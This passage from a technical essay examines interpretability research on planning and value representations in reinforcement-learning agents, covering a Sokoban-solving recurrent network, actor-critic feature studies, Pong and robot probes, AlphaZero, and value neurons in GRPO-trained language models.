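|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit marks only the first square of the long route, and the network computes the rest. But the edit also keeps the short route closed at every step, which leaves the long one as the obvious alternative. The result shows that the arrows guide the agent, but not that it would carry out whatever plan someone wrote into its memory.

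The network does not seem to follow every plan imposed on it. In a 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the planned direction of a box in difficult standard levels, and the push changed accordingly in 49.3 per cent of cases. Many of the failed edits would have pushed the box somewhere it could not usefully leave, such as against a wall. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when the team counted a case as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. When they stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

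Edits to the agent's planned path had worked best in the hand-built levels but did much worse here, at 7.1 per cent, or 20.7 per cent on the more generous count. One likely reason is that the agent's path matters only while it isn't pushing a box. The plan seems to be mainly about the boxes, with the agent's walking fitted around them.

### How the weights build a path

A probe can find a plan without showing how the network made it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, therefore examined the weights of the DRC from the 2024 paper and inspected all 96 of its channels by hand. Twenty channels mark squares from which the agent will push a box in a particular direction, ten mark squares from which the agent itself will move in a particular direction, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 channels the path channels.

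To check whether the plan is stored in these channels, they replaced the channels' contents with what the network would have computed from the previous board alone, which erased anything it had built up earlier. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

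The weights between channels form small grids called kernels, which determine how activity at one square affects the squares next to it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the main steps in building a path:

1. Kernels that read the board start short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets.
2. Other kernels extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The kernels that carry a path straight on are stronger than those that make it turn, so paths tend to turn only where they can't continue straight.
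3. Walls, boxes and targets add negative activation that stops a path from running through them.
4. If a path reaches a dead end, the negative activation there spreads back along it and weakens the earlier pushes.
5. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The agent-movement channels then copy the box's path, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it. A few other channels select the next move.

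When a plan pushes two boxes across the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push in separate long-term channels, where competition between directions can't suppress it. After the earlier push, the network moves the later one into the short-term channels.

The researchers tested the pruning in a 20 × 20 level where a path growing back from the target runs into a wall. Normally, negative activation spreads back from the wall and the network tries a different turn. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and drew it through the wall. They repeated this edit at points in 512 levels where a planned push had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. The lower figure is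 not surprising, because negative activation in the short-term channels also helps the network choose between directions.

### One small board by hand

A small board can illustrate a much simplified version of the process. A is the agent, B the box, T the target and # a wall. The digits label squares the box might cross.

```
#  #  #  #  #  #
#  A  .  .  .  #
#  .  B  1  2  #
#  .  3  #  #  #
#  .  4  5  T  #
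#  #  #  #  #  #
```

The target is below the box and to its right. The box could go down to square 4 and then right. It can't go right to square 2 and then down, because square 2 has a wall below it and another to its right. A box pushed there would be stuck, because the agent could never get behind it to push it out.

Write "3-down" for a push down off square 3. Suppose that a path passes on 0.8 of its strength each time it grows by a square, that a dead end produces an activation of −2, and that negative activation also keeps 0.8 of its strength with each square it travels back. (These numbers are invented. In the real network positive activation spreads back too, but leaving that out keeps the sums short.)

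| Tick | Route to the right | Route down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B-right = 1 | B-down = 1 and, from the target, 5-right = 1 |
| 1 | 1-right = 0.8 | 3-down = 0.8 and 4-right = 0.8, so the two pieces join |
| 2 | dead end at square 2 = −2 | no change |
| 3 | 1-right = 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 | no change |
| 4 | B-right = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 | no change |

The two directions at the box's square now compete. If each is reduced by the other's strength, down falls to 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, while right falls to 0.36 − 1 = −0.64 and switches off. The plan is down, down, right, right. The agent needs seven moves to carry it out, including three to get into position. If this were the whole level, the agent would score 1 + 10 − 0.7 = 10.3 points.

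Changing the −2 to +2 has the same effect as the researchers' edit at the wall. Nothing weakens the route to the right, so B-right stays equal to B-down, and the box may end up in the corner.

### A level too large for the trained weights

Taufeeque and colleagues used their account to fix a failure in the network. The network, trained only on 10 × 10 boards (including the outer walls), could solve the 20 × 20 level from the pruning test but not 30 × 30 or 40 × 40 versions of the same layout. The activations showed that it failed because paths faded as they grew. On the largest board, it could not extend them beyond 10 to 15 squares.

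The team multiplied the kernels that update the memory by 1.2, without further training, and the network solved the 40 × 40 level. The same change raised the largest zigzag corridor it could handle from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop that the network could no longer back out of.

The small board suggests why the size of the factor matters. A path that keeps 0.8 of its strength at each square has about 0.001 left after 30 squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises the fraction kept at each square to 0.96, which leaves 0.29 after 30 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, and the signal would grow thirtyfold. The network caps real activations, so they can't grow like that, but it would be hard for a dead end to cancel a path that never fades.

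This is good evidence for the account of how paths grow, because the researchers worked out the change from the mechanism and it had the effect they predicted. It is weaker evidence about how the network chooses between paths that both work.

### Feasibility or value

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a path works like a value function, because the network spreads that strength along the path and keeps the strongest option. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, more cautiously call it "sort of a value function". In their 2024 paper, they had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest value, partly because they found no mechanism for comparing values. Their later work found that the network compares path strengths, but whether strength amounts to value depends on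 what makes a path strong.

On the small board, the choice of route depends only on the layout. Suppose we replace the inner walls with floor, so that both routes work and take four pushes, and the designers then deduct 5 points for pushing a box over square 3. The two routes still tie, because the sums don't include points. (The real network breaks such ties because its weights are slightly stronger for down than for right.) A trained network could learn to put negative activation on square 3, and the existing kernels would carry it back along the path just as they do from a wall. The same mechanism could therefore compare values if training taught the network to represent them.

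The best test so far used path length. Each step loses points, so a path's value should fall as it gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues put two paths from a box to a target in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which would lose at least 0.6 more points. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter path.

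The network apparently keeps the path that connects first, or the stronger one if both connect at the same time. In ordinary play this is usually the shorter route, because paths grow at a steady rate and short ones finish sooner. This rule probably also explains why the network returns to a better plan when researchers stop interfering. The network need not represent the length of either route, or any penalty for taking it, to act as if it prefers short routes.

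Bush and colleagues observed the network revising plans that couldn't work, such as pushing a box where it would seal a corridor and make the rest of the level impossible, or pushing two boxes onto the same target. They take these revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. That seems fair, but the network may only be evaluating whether a plan can work.

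An earlier network solved mazes only by filling dead ends. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes how negative activation spreads from each dead end to the nearest junction, and continues past the junction if every branch leading into it is negative. These mazes have no loops, so only one route joins any two points, and that route is all that remains once the dead ends are filled. The Sokoban network also has to choose between routes that would both work.

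Sokoban gives a network little reason to learn more than this. Every target is worth the same, and most of the points come from finishing the level, which depends on whether the whole plan is feasible. A better test would train a network on targets worth different amounts, then place a low-value and a high-value target equally close to a box. If the path to the high-value target were stronger from the start, the path strengths would encode value.

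For now, the known pruning signal is best described as a feasibility check, followed by a race between the plans that pass. That description may be incomplete, because the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The network does select among plans internally, but it is harder to say whether it does so for the sake of a goal.

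### Whether anything represents boxes on targets

The path channels are the most instruction-like signals in any of the networks discussed so far. The mouse's channel 55 could be a report of where the cheese is, but a path channel can represent that the agent will push a box left off a certain square in 20 moves. Nothing on the present board makes that true, and it becomes true because the agent makes the push.

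Taufeeque and colleagues measured something close to this difference. They tried to predict each channel from the positions of the objects on the board, first alone and then together with the agent's later moves. Adding the later moves raised the average correlation from 0.21 to 0.66 for the path channels for box pushes, which are mostly about what the agent will do. It rose only from 0.71 to 0.77 for the eight channels that mainly mark targets, since these mostly describe the board.

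Even so, the path channels resemble intentions more than desires under the planning theory of intention, which the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). The channels concern the distant future, they settle conflicts between competing routes, and later parts of the plan have to fit around them. An intention to push a box left usually serves a further goal, which here would be getting the boxes onto the targets. We therefore need to know whether the network represents that outcome as something to bring about.

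Bush and colleagues suggest that the network's search has the goal of finding a workable route from a box to a target. When they showed it boards with no agent on them, it still planned paths from boxes to targets, though in some of these levels it later lost the plan for unknown reasons. Planning without an agent shows that the procedure is general, and suggests that it starts automatically whenever boxes and targets are in view, even if the agent can't act on them.

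More specific candidates are weak. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next. The probe was only moderately accurate, and editing along its direction changed the agent's action as intended in just 4.6 per cent of cases. One channel in the last layer seems more promising because it is active at boxes and targets that still need dealing with. But this description covers only when the channel is active, not how it affects the agent's choices, and the channel could merely record which boxes and targets remain.

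The goal of the plans may instead lie in the network's weights. Some kernels start paths at targets and others stop them there. If these kernels started and stopped paths at corners instead, the rest of the network would presumably plan routes for pushing boxes into corners. The goal would then be like the toy mouse's appetite for cheese, a fixed feature of how the policy responds rather than a state it can represent, compare or change.

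### What the critic contributed

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC as an actor and critic on a shared trunk. They used the critic's estimate as the baseline for each action and in place of the rewards that came after a recording stopped.

The critic's estimates matter in Sokoban because the worst mistakes carry almost no immediate penalty. Suppose the critic estimates 8 points before a push that ruins the level and 2 points after it. Ignoring discounting, the one-step difference is −0.1 + 2 − 8 = −6.1, so the push becomes less likely even though its immediate penalty was only 0.1. Training with a critic that gives ruined levels lower values can therefore make the policy less likely to ruin them, and may partly explain the pruning of dead ends.

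At test time, the critic's estimate plays no part in the choice of move. The trunk draws, prunes and selects paths, and the policy head turns the result into a move. The experiments on large boards demonstrate this unusually directly. The network's final layers, including those that produce the critic's estimate, accept only 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small readout that picks the next move from the trunk's activations. The readout agreed with the original policy only 77.9 per cent of the time on medium-difficulty levels, yet with it the network could still solve some levels much larger than any it had trained on.

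The critic's loss still helped to train the trunk. Taufeeque and colleagues guess that the critic makes its estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. That count would indicate how many steps remain, which path strength does not. The network would then use the length of its plan to predict the score, but choose between paths on some other basis.

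## Whether policy networks carry their own estimates of value

The Sokoban network's critic may estimate the score from the length of the plan, but the network doesn't seem to use that estimate to choose its route. If policies in general can act well without estimating value, a value signal inside one may be a by-product of training the critic and have no effect on what the agent does. Such a by-product would not support the claim that the policy alone has desires, which requires representations of goals or value that guide action.

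A policy may not need an estimate of how good the agent's prospects are, because it only has to compare actions correctly. A softmax policy gives each action a score, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If right scores 1 and left scores 0, the agent goes right with probability e / (e + 1), or 0.73. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same probability. Adding the value of the current state to every score would also leave the probabilities unchanged, since that value is the same for every action.

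### An inspector that needs two states

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the point with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part and earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or has inspected the whole line.

They ask what the smallest adequate representation would be for the actor and for the critic. They call a representation optimal if it allows the lowest possible loss and no representation with fewer distinct states does as well. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, there is no discounting, half the parts are defective at every stage, and the inspector never makes a mistake. The value then equals the number of parts left.

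| Parts left | Current part | Actor's state | Critic's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | good | accept | 3 |
| 3 | defective | reject | 3 |
| 2 | good | accept | 2 |
| 2 | defective | reject | 2 |
| 1 | good | accept | 1 |
| 1 | defective | reject | 1 |

The actor needs only two states, "accept" and "reject". These carry no information about value, because a good part is as likely with three parts left as with one. They also carry none about dynamics, meaning how one state leads to the next, because a good part can be followed by a good or a defective one. The critic's states track how many parts are left, so they follow each other in a fixed order but are useless for inspecting parts. An agent that knew only how many parts were left would do best to reject everything, because accepting a defective part would end the episode.

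So an optimal policy need not contain an estimate of value. But training doesn't necessarily remove information that a network doesn't need. The definition also covers only the features that the policy head receives. A network could estimate values in earlier layers, use them to work out the best action, and pass only the result to the head. Such estimates could help in a maze, where the right turn depends on what lies beyond it, but the inspector doesn't need them because its best action depends only on the part in front of it.

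*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes a similar case in Ninja, a platform game from the Procgen collection. Two levels open with scenes that differ only in decoration, and moving right is best in both. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, for the same reward of 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, the values of the opening states are 9.76 and 9.51. A critic can predict that difference only by relying on something like the background colour, which doesn't help in choosing a move.

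### How much value information trained actors keep

To see what trained networks do, Garcin and colleagues measured mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ], summed over all pairs of x and y

The mutual information between X and Y is zero if they are independent. If the inspector is equally likely to have one, two or three parts left, the critic's state carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about value, and the actor's state carries none.

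In one study, PPO agents trained on the 16 Procgen games. Some used a trunk shared by the policy and value function, and others used a separate network for each. The study compared the features each network passed to its final layer. "Value" here means the discounted reward the agent went on to collect. The figures show how each separate network differed from a shared trunk.

| What the features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
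|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action came between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are successive | −96% | +324% |

Most of these results fit a division of labour between actor and critic, but the value result does not. The paper's abstract describes the critic as specialising in value, yet the actor's value information rose almost as much, by 37 per cent. Garcin and colleagues return to this figure later and call it surprising, so it is not a misprint. A separate PPO actor is not trained to predict value.

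The separate actor's features held more value information because its observations contained more, not because the actor had become better at extracting it. Garcin and colleagues calculated what share of the value information in the observations survived in the features. It was 89.3 per cent for the shared trunk and 90.1 per cent for the separate actor, a difference well within the margin of error. Agents with separate networks visited states that contained more information about future reward, which Garcin and colleagues attribute to the critic's influence on exploration. If the share stayed near 90 per cent while the total in the features rose by 37 per cent, the observations must have carried roughly 36 per cent more value information, though averaging over games makes this only approximate.

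*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) warns that measurements on any agent's own play mix what its network represents with which states it tends to visit. The paper therefore adds a second probe that uses random play.

The separate critic kept 93.7 per cent of the available value information, hardly more than the actor. So a policy can hold plenty of information about value even when no critic's loss has trained its weights. But this doesn't show that the policy estimates value. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that an image contains the same information after someone scrambles its pixels. An actor that tracks the positions of the mouse and the cheese also has most of the information needed to calculate the value, whether or not it does so.

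Changing how much value information the actor keeps gives some idea of whether that information is useful. MICo, an extra training objective, arranges a network's features according to differences in value. It raised the PPO actor's share of value information to 98.6 per cent, and agents trained with it generally scored worse. Training the actor to predict the effects of its actions lowered the share to 62.6 per cent, with a wide margin of error, and did not improve PPO's scores.

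The phasic policy gradient algorithm regularly trains the actor's own network to predict value, and it outperforms PPO when this training uses large, varied batches. Garcin and colleagues conclude that such training helps when the actor learns features that hold across levels. They suspect it matters less whether those features concern value or something else. This is reasonable evidence that learning to predict value can help a policy, but not that the policy consults a value estimate when it acts.

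### A search for value in a Pong player

In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues trained agents with PPO to play Pong against each other, then looked for an estimate of value inside them. They mostly studied one agent whose policy and critic were separate networks. They thought the policy would probably need some representation of value to choose its actions.

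To train a probe for value without labelled examples, researchers adapted contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a network's activations that obeys a known rule. In Pong one player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth 0.6 to one player should be worth −0.6 to the opponent. The researchers ran the network on each moment of play from both players' viewpoints and penalised the probe if its two outputs didn't sum to zero. A probe that always output 0 would satisfy this rule, so they added a second term to the training loss to discourage that answer.

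Quantities other than value also satisfy the rule. For example, a probe could output +1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own. Switching viewpoints reverses the sign, so the two outputs always sum to 0, and neither output is ever 0. The probe does perfectly on both terms without measuring who is likely to win the point.

In the policy network and the early layers of the critic, the probes often detected which side the ball was on or approaching instead of value. Changing the weight of the second term did little to help. The method had some success finding value in the critic's late layers with particular versions of the loss.

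The team also trained supervised probes, using the value head's output as labels, and these did find value in the separate policy. That network had not been trained on a critic's loss, so the signal can't be a by-product of one. But the project was exploratory, and the team did not calculate how closely any probe matched the critic's estimates or the actual rewards. The critic also estimated value poorly, rating most positions as about even until the ball had passed the agent. A probe could reproduce much of that pattern from the ball's position, which a Pong policy has to track anyway.

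A reader suggested making artificial scenes in which the paddle misses the ball by a steadily larger distance, to see whether the probe's output changes as expected reward should. The same reader had doubts about the team's idea of training probes on a policy using the rewards that followed each state, calling it "cheating" because it becomes hard to separate what will happen from what the agent "thought" would happen. This objection seems right, since a probe trained on real outcomes may succeed because the activations describe the game well enough for it to predict the score. To show that the probe had found the agent's own estimate, the team would need to find positions where the agent misjudges its chances and check that the probe makes the same mistake.

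### Progress signals in a robot without a critic

Another way to rule out that a policy's value estimates are a by-product of a critic is to study a policy that never had one. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this with π0.5, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations and turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks.

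Their probe predicted the fraction of a demonstration still to come, 1 − t/T at step t of T. If a task gives one reward on completion, its discounted value rises as this fraction falls, so progress can serve as a proxy for value as long as the attempt succeeds. A linear probe on an early layer achieved an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Probing could also decode progress, though less accurately, from the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on, before any training on robots.

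The team then changed the object named in the instruction, so that "put the pear onto the plate" became "put the apple onto the plate", but kept the images the same. The probe's output hardly changed, so it was apparently tracking how far along the task looked in the images, regardless of the instruction. A new probe, trained on a deeper layer with mismatched instructions labelled as no progress, did respond to the wording, but its R² was only 0.33.

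Steering also failed. The team shifted activations at an early layer to indicate that the robot was 20 per cent further through the task than it was. The robot's movements did not become more like those from later in the demonstration, and probes on later layers did not detect the change. The test used only five demonstrations and edited one layer, so it can't rule out a value-like signal that guides the robot in some other form. It does show that a probe can detect something like value very accurately even when there is no critic and the policy doesn't use what the probe detects.

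A follow-up, *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), used the signal to detect failures. Its monitor raises an alarm when the decoded progress falls too far behind that of the average successful run. A failed run got a higher alarm score than a successful one about 79 per cent of the time on six simulated tasks and 78 per cent of the time on six real tasks.

This looks like evidence that the signal tracks when a run is going badly, but elapsed time may explain some of it. Suppose the probe always outputs 0.5. When the average run would have finished, the expected fraction remaining is 0, so the gap is 0.5. If the robot continues for another half of that time, the expected fraction falls to -0.5 and the gap grows to 1.0. Failed runs continue until time runs out, so even a constant output would give many of them high scores.

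### Evaluations in AlphaZero's shared trunk

The best-known probes for evaluation were trained earlier, on a network whose policy and critic share nearly all their layers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, has a trunk of 20 layers that feeds a policy head and a value head. McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes throughout the trunk to predict human chess concepts, including simple ones such as whether a player still has both bishops. The concept closest to value was the overall score that the chess program Stockfish 8 gives a position.

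Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps, the probes on its activations after ten layers predicted Stockfish's score with an r² above 0.75. McGrath and colleagues used the same collection of human games at every stage of training, so the improvement can't have come from a change in the positions AlphaZero was reaching.

Among the probe's largest errors were 12 cases where it scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can leave this out because Stockfish's search follows up captures separately. AlphaZero's activations already seem to reflect the threat.

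None of this shows that AlphaZero's policy uses an evaluation, because the probes measure only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues stress. The value head's loss also trains the shared trunk to support an evaluation, so we should expect to find one there even if the policy head doesn't use it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and had four leading grandmasters study them, but it examined what humans could learn from the program.

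The robot in the corridor makes the problem concrete. Give its trunk two units. D is +1 if the charger is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and N is the number of steps to the charger. The heads compute

score for going right over left = 2 × D + 0 × N

estimate of value = 10 − N

The losses from both heads train the trunk, but N doesn't affect the policy's loss, so only the critic's loss trains the trunk to compute N. After training, an engineer deletes the value head. The trunk still computes N, and a probe can recover the value exactly, but overwriting N doesn't change what the robot does.

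A policy head could also learn to use a feature that the critic's loss had created. The feature would then guide action, and its origin wouldn't count against the policy-only claim, because that claim is about what happens at run time. Researchers can't distinguish this from the case above with a probe, so they have to edit the feature and see whether the policy's output changes.

Sharing can also distort what a policy would otherwise represent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the critic's loss dominates, the trunk may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. Training the two separately avoids both problems, but researchers have disagreed about how much this harms learning. Raileanu and Fergus cite experiments in which policies trained without the critic's gradients made no visible progress on many Procgen games. They attribute this to the policy's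 own learning signal, which is sparse and noisy, whereas predicting value helps a network learn useful features. They instead had the policy network predict advantages. Garcin and colleagues, however, found that plain PPO with separate networks beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. So a policy can learn these games without any value loss, at least with suitable training settings.

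### Whether the policy follows the value head

If a policy chose actions using the critic's value estimates, it should move toward the states with the highest estimates. Langosco and colleagues found a clear mismatch in CoinRun, another Procgen game, where the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of a level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall in a typical episode, but the agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

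An agent that followed the critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The policy could still have its own value estimate, which always increases further to the right, but a simple habit of moving right would explain the result equally well. Training included no permeable walls, so the policy and critic may disagree much less often in familiar levels.

A shared trunk doesn't guarantee that the policy and value heads agree, either. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on games small enough that the correct result of a position is known. In some tic-tac-toe positions, the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The training loss has a separate term for each head and none for consistency between them. A version that started its training games from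 random positions learned accurate values across the whole game, but its policy still often disagreed with them.

To measure the mismatch, Grupen and colleagues turned the value estimates into a second policy, which looks one move ahead:

π_v(a | s) = e^(v(state after a)) / Σ e^(v(state after b)), summed over all legal moves b

mismatch = Σ π_p(a | s) × log[ π_p(a | s) / π_v(a | s) ], summed over all legal moves a

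Here v is the value head's estimate and π_p is AlphaZero's usual policy. The mismatch averaged 1.41 on a set of 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe positions and 0.975 on a set of Connect Four positions.

These figures overstate how much the heads disagree. Suppose one move wins (value 1), three moves lose (value −1), and the policy always plays the winning move. The heads agree completely, but π_v gives the winning move a probability of only 0.71, so the mismatch is 0.34. The team also found its positions by making AlphaZero play its worst moves and keeping the endgames where the value estimates were badly wrong. π_p comes from AlphaZero's search, which uses the value head. The examples show that the heads can contradict each other, but the averages don't measure how often they do in normal play.

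The maze network would be a good place to test this. Before publishing their results, its investigators asked readers to predict how often the policy's most probable action would be the one the value head favoured. For example, if the value head assigned 5 to the state reached by going left and 10 to the state reached by going right, the two would agree when the policy's most probable action was to go right. The investigators asked separately about decision squares, about all squares in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and about the top-right region of the training mazes.

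Mini and colleagues don't seem to have published how often the policy and value heads agree; their reported results concern the mouse's routes and the edits that change them. Frequent agreement would be hard to interpret anyway, since both heads learned from the same episodes, and a policy of well-trained habits would usually agree with an accurate value head. Disagreement at the decision squares would be more informative. If the value head's estimates favoured the cheese in mazes where the mouse goes toward the corner, a probe that recovered those estimates from the trunk would have found a preference that the mouse doesn't act on.

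## Goal and value signals in language models

A value signal inside a game-playing policy is hard to interpret when a critic helped train the same layers. Language models offer a cleaner test because developers now train many of them by reinforcement learning without a critic, and researchers can sometimes examine the same model before that training. Researchers can also change a language model's goal, or how much it favours something, by adding a sentence to the prompt, which they could not do with the mouse or the chess network.

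A language model can be treated as a policy in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). A signal inside the model might predict whether the model will succeed, make one action more likely than another, or do both. Only a signal that affects action supports the claim that policies contain desire-like states.

### Scoring answers against a group

A critic for a language model is expensive, because it is often a second network about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training compares each score with the group's average:

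advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

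Every token in the first answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the others gets −0.58. The program then updates the policy with a clipped objective like PPO's. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have got only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

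GRPO still uses an estimate of value, but the training program computes it by averaging the scores of a group of sampled answers, and it applies only to the start of an answer. A critic could lower its estimate partway through an answer that had gone wrong, whereas GRPO gives a mistake the same advantage as the sound steps around it. GRPO doesn't directly train the network to estimate how well its answer will do, so any such estimate must have come from learning to predict text or from learning to answer well.

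### Neurons that predict a right answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value estimates in a model's hidden state, the set of activations that a layer passes on. They call each of these activations a neuron. They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, on one layer's activations while a model worked through problems. The reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the probe learned from one-step temporal differences, much as a critic does. Because there was almost no discounting and the reward came only at the end, the value is roughly the probability that the model will get the answer right if it continues.

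To find out how many neurons the probe needed, Xu and colleagues ranked them by the total size of the probe's weights on each, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe did about as well with only 1 per cent of the neurons left. The researchers call these value neurons, by analogy with cells in animal brains that respond to how valuable a stimulus is.

Accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a question the model goes on to answer correctly than to one it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52.

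That result is modest because question length alone gave 0.62. For the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues also used whichever number of neurons gave the best score, which favours their method. Much of this early signal may reflect how hard a question looks. The AUC was mostly above 0.8 at the last token of the answer, on another set of maths problems.

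The "dopamine neurons" are named after brain cells whose activity tracks the difference between expected and actual reward. To find them, the researchers split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each one. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed when started just before a paragraph and 7 of 8 succeed when started just after it, the paragraph has raised the chance of success by about 0.63. The researchers trained a probe to predict these changes, using only paragraphs where the change was larger than 0.3, and used the same pruning to pick out a small set of neurons.

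In one example, the activation of a neuron in layer 5 peaks when the model finds the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail. In another, the activation dips when the model makes a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. The overall result is less clear than these examples. The rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured changes averaged 0.28 across all layers of one 7-billion-parameter model, where 1 would be perfect.

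Even so, using the signal to select text improved accuracy on maths problems. Xu and colleagues had models write four candidates for each next paragraph, and an outside program kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Accuracy averaged 72.3 per cent over three models, compared with 66.1 per cent when the program chose at random. Because the program made the choice, the gain doesn't show that the models use the signal themselves.

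### Where the value neurons came from

Xu and colleagues don't say which of their models were trained with a critic. The name of one, Qwen2.5-7B-PPO-Zero, indicates that it was trained with PPO, which normally uses a critic. They ran most of their experiments on models from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which used GRPO. PPO-Zero and one of the SimpleRL-Zoo models both started from Qwen-2.5-7B, so the researchers could compare the two with each other and with their shared base model.

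They trained a value probe on each model and took the top 1 per cent of neurons. To compare two sets, they divided the number of neurons in both by the number in either. Two random sets of this size would score about 0.005. The last column here converts each score into the share of one set that also appears in the other.

| Models compared | Overlap score | Neurons in common |
|---|---|---|
| Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.283 | 44% |
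| Base and PPO-Zero | 0.290 | 45% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | 0.236 | 38% |

The overlap suggests that much of the signal was there before reinforcement learning, with or without a critic. That would fit an earlier result in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025), which studied Llama 3 70B as it solved reinforcement learning problems from examples in its prompt.

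But the comparison covers only the positions of the neurons, not how accurately the base model's neurons predict success. The positions might also match for a reason unrelated to value. Some neurons in a language model have unusually large activations, and further training may leave these mostly in the same positions. If the probe tends to select them, the sets will overlap whatever the neurons represent. Xu and colleagues list this as a possible confound.

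The neurons transfer across data to some extent. The sets of neurons found on three benchmarks overlapped more than expected by chance, and a probe trained on one collection of maths problems had an AUC of 0.692 on another, compared with 0.661 for question length. Llama and Phi models also have small sets of value neurons, but the evidence that the same positions matter in different models comes only from models that share a base model.

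### What disabling them shows

Xu and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter in the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model by setting the top 1 per cent to zero in one layer at a time. The intact model solved 75.2 per cent of a set of maths problems.

| Layer | Value neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

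Disabling the layer 2 neurons also cut accuracy on easier maths problems from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, and on science questions from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent. It made little difference on two tests of factual recall, where one score rose by 3.6 points and the other fell by 3.0. The researchers suggest that the neurons are specifically related to reward, though they call the evidence preliminary.

Damage to neurons that have nothing to do with value could also impair reasoning more than recall, because a maths solution can take many steps while naming a fact may take only a few words. If the damage gave the model a 2 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, it would get a 50-step solution right 36 per cent of the time and a one-step answer right 98 per cent of the time.

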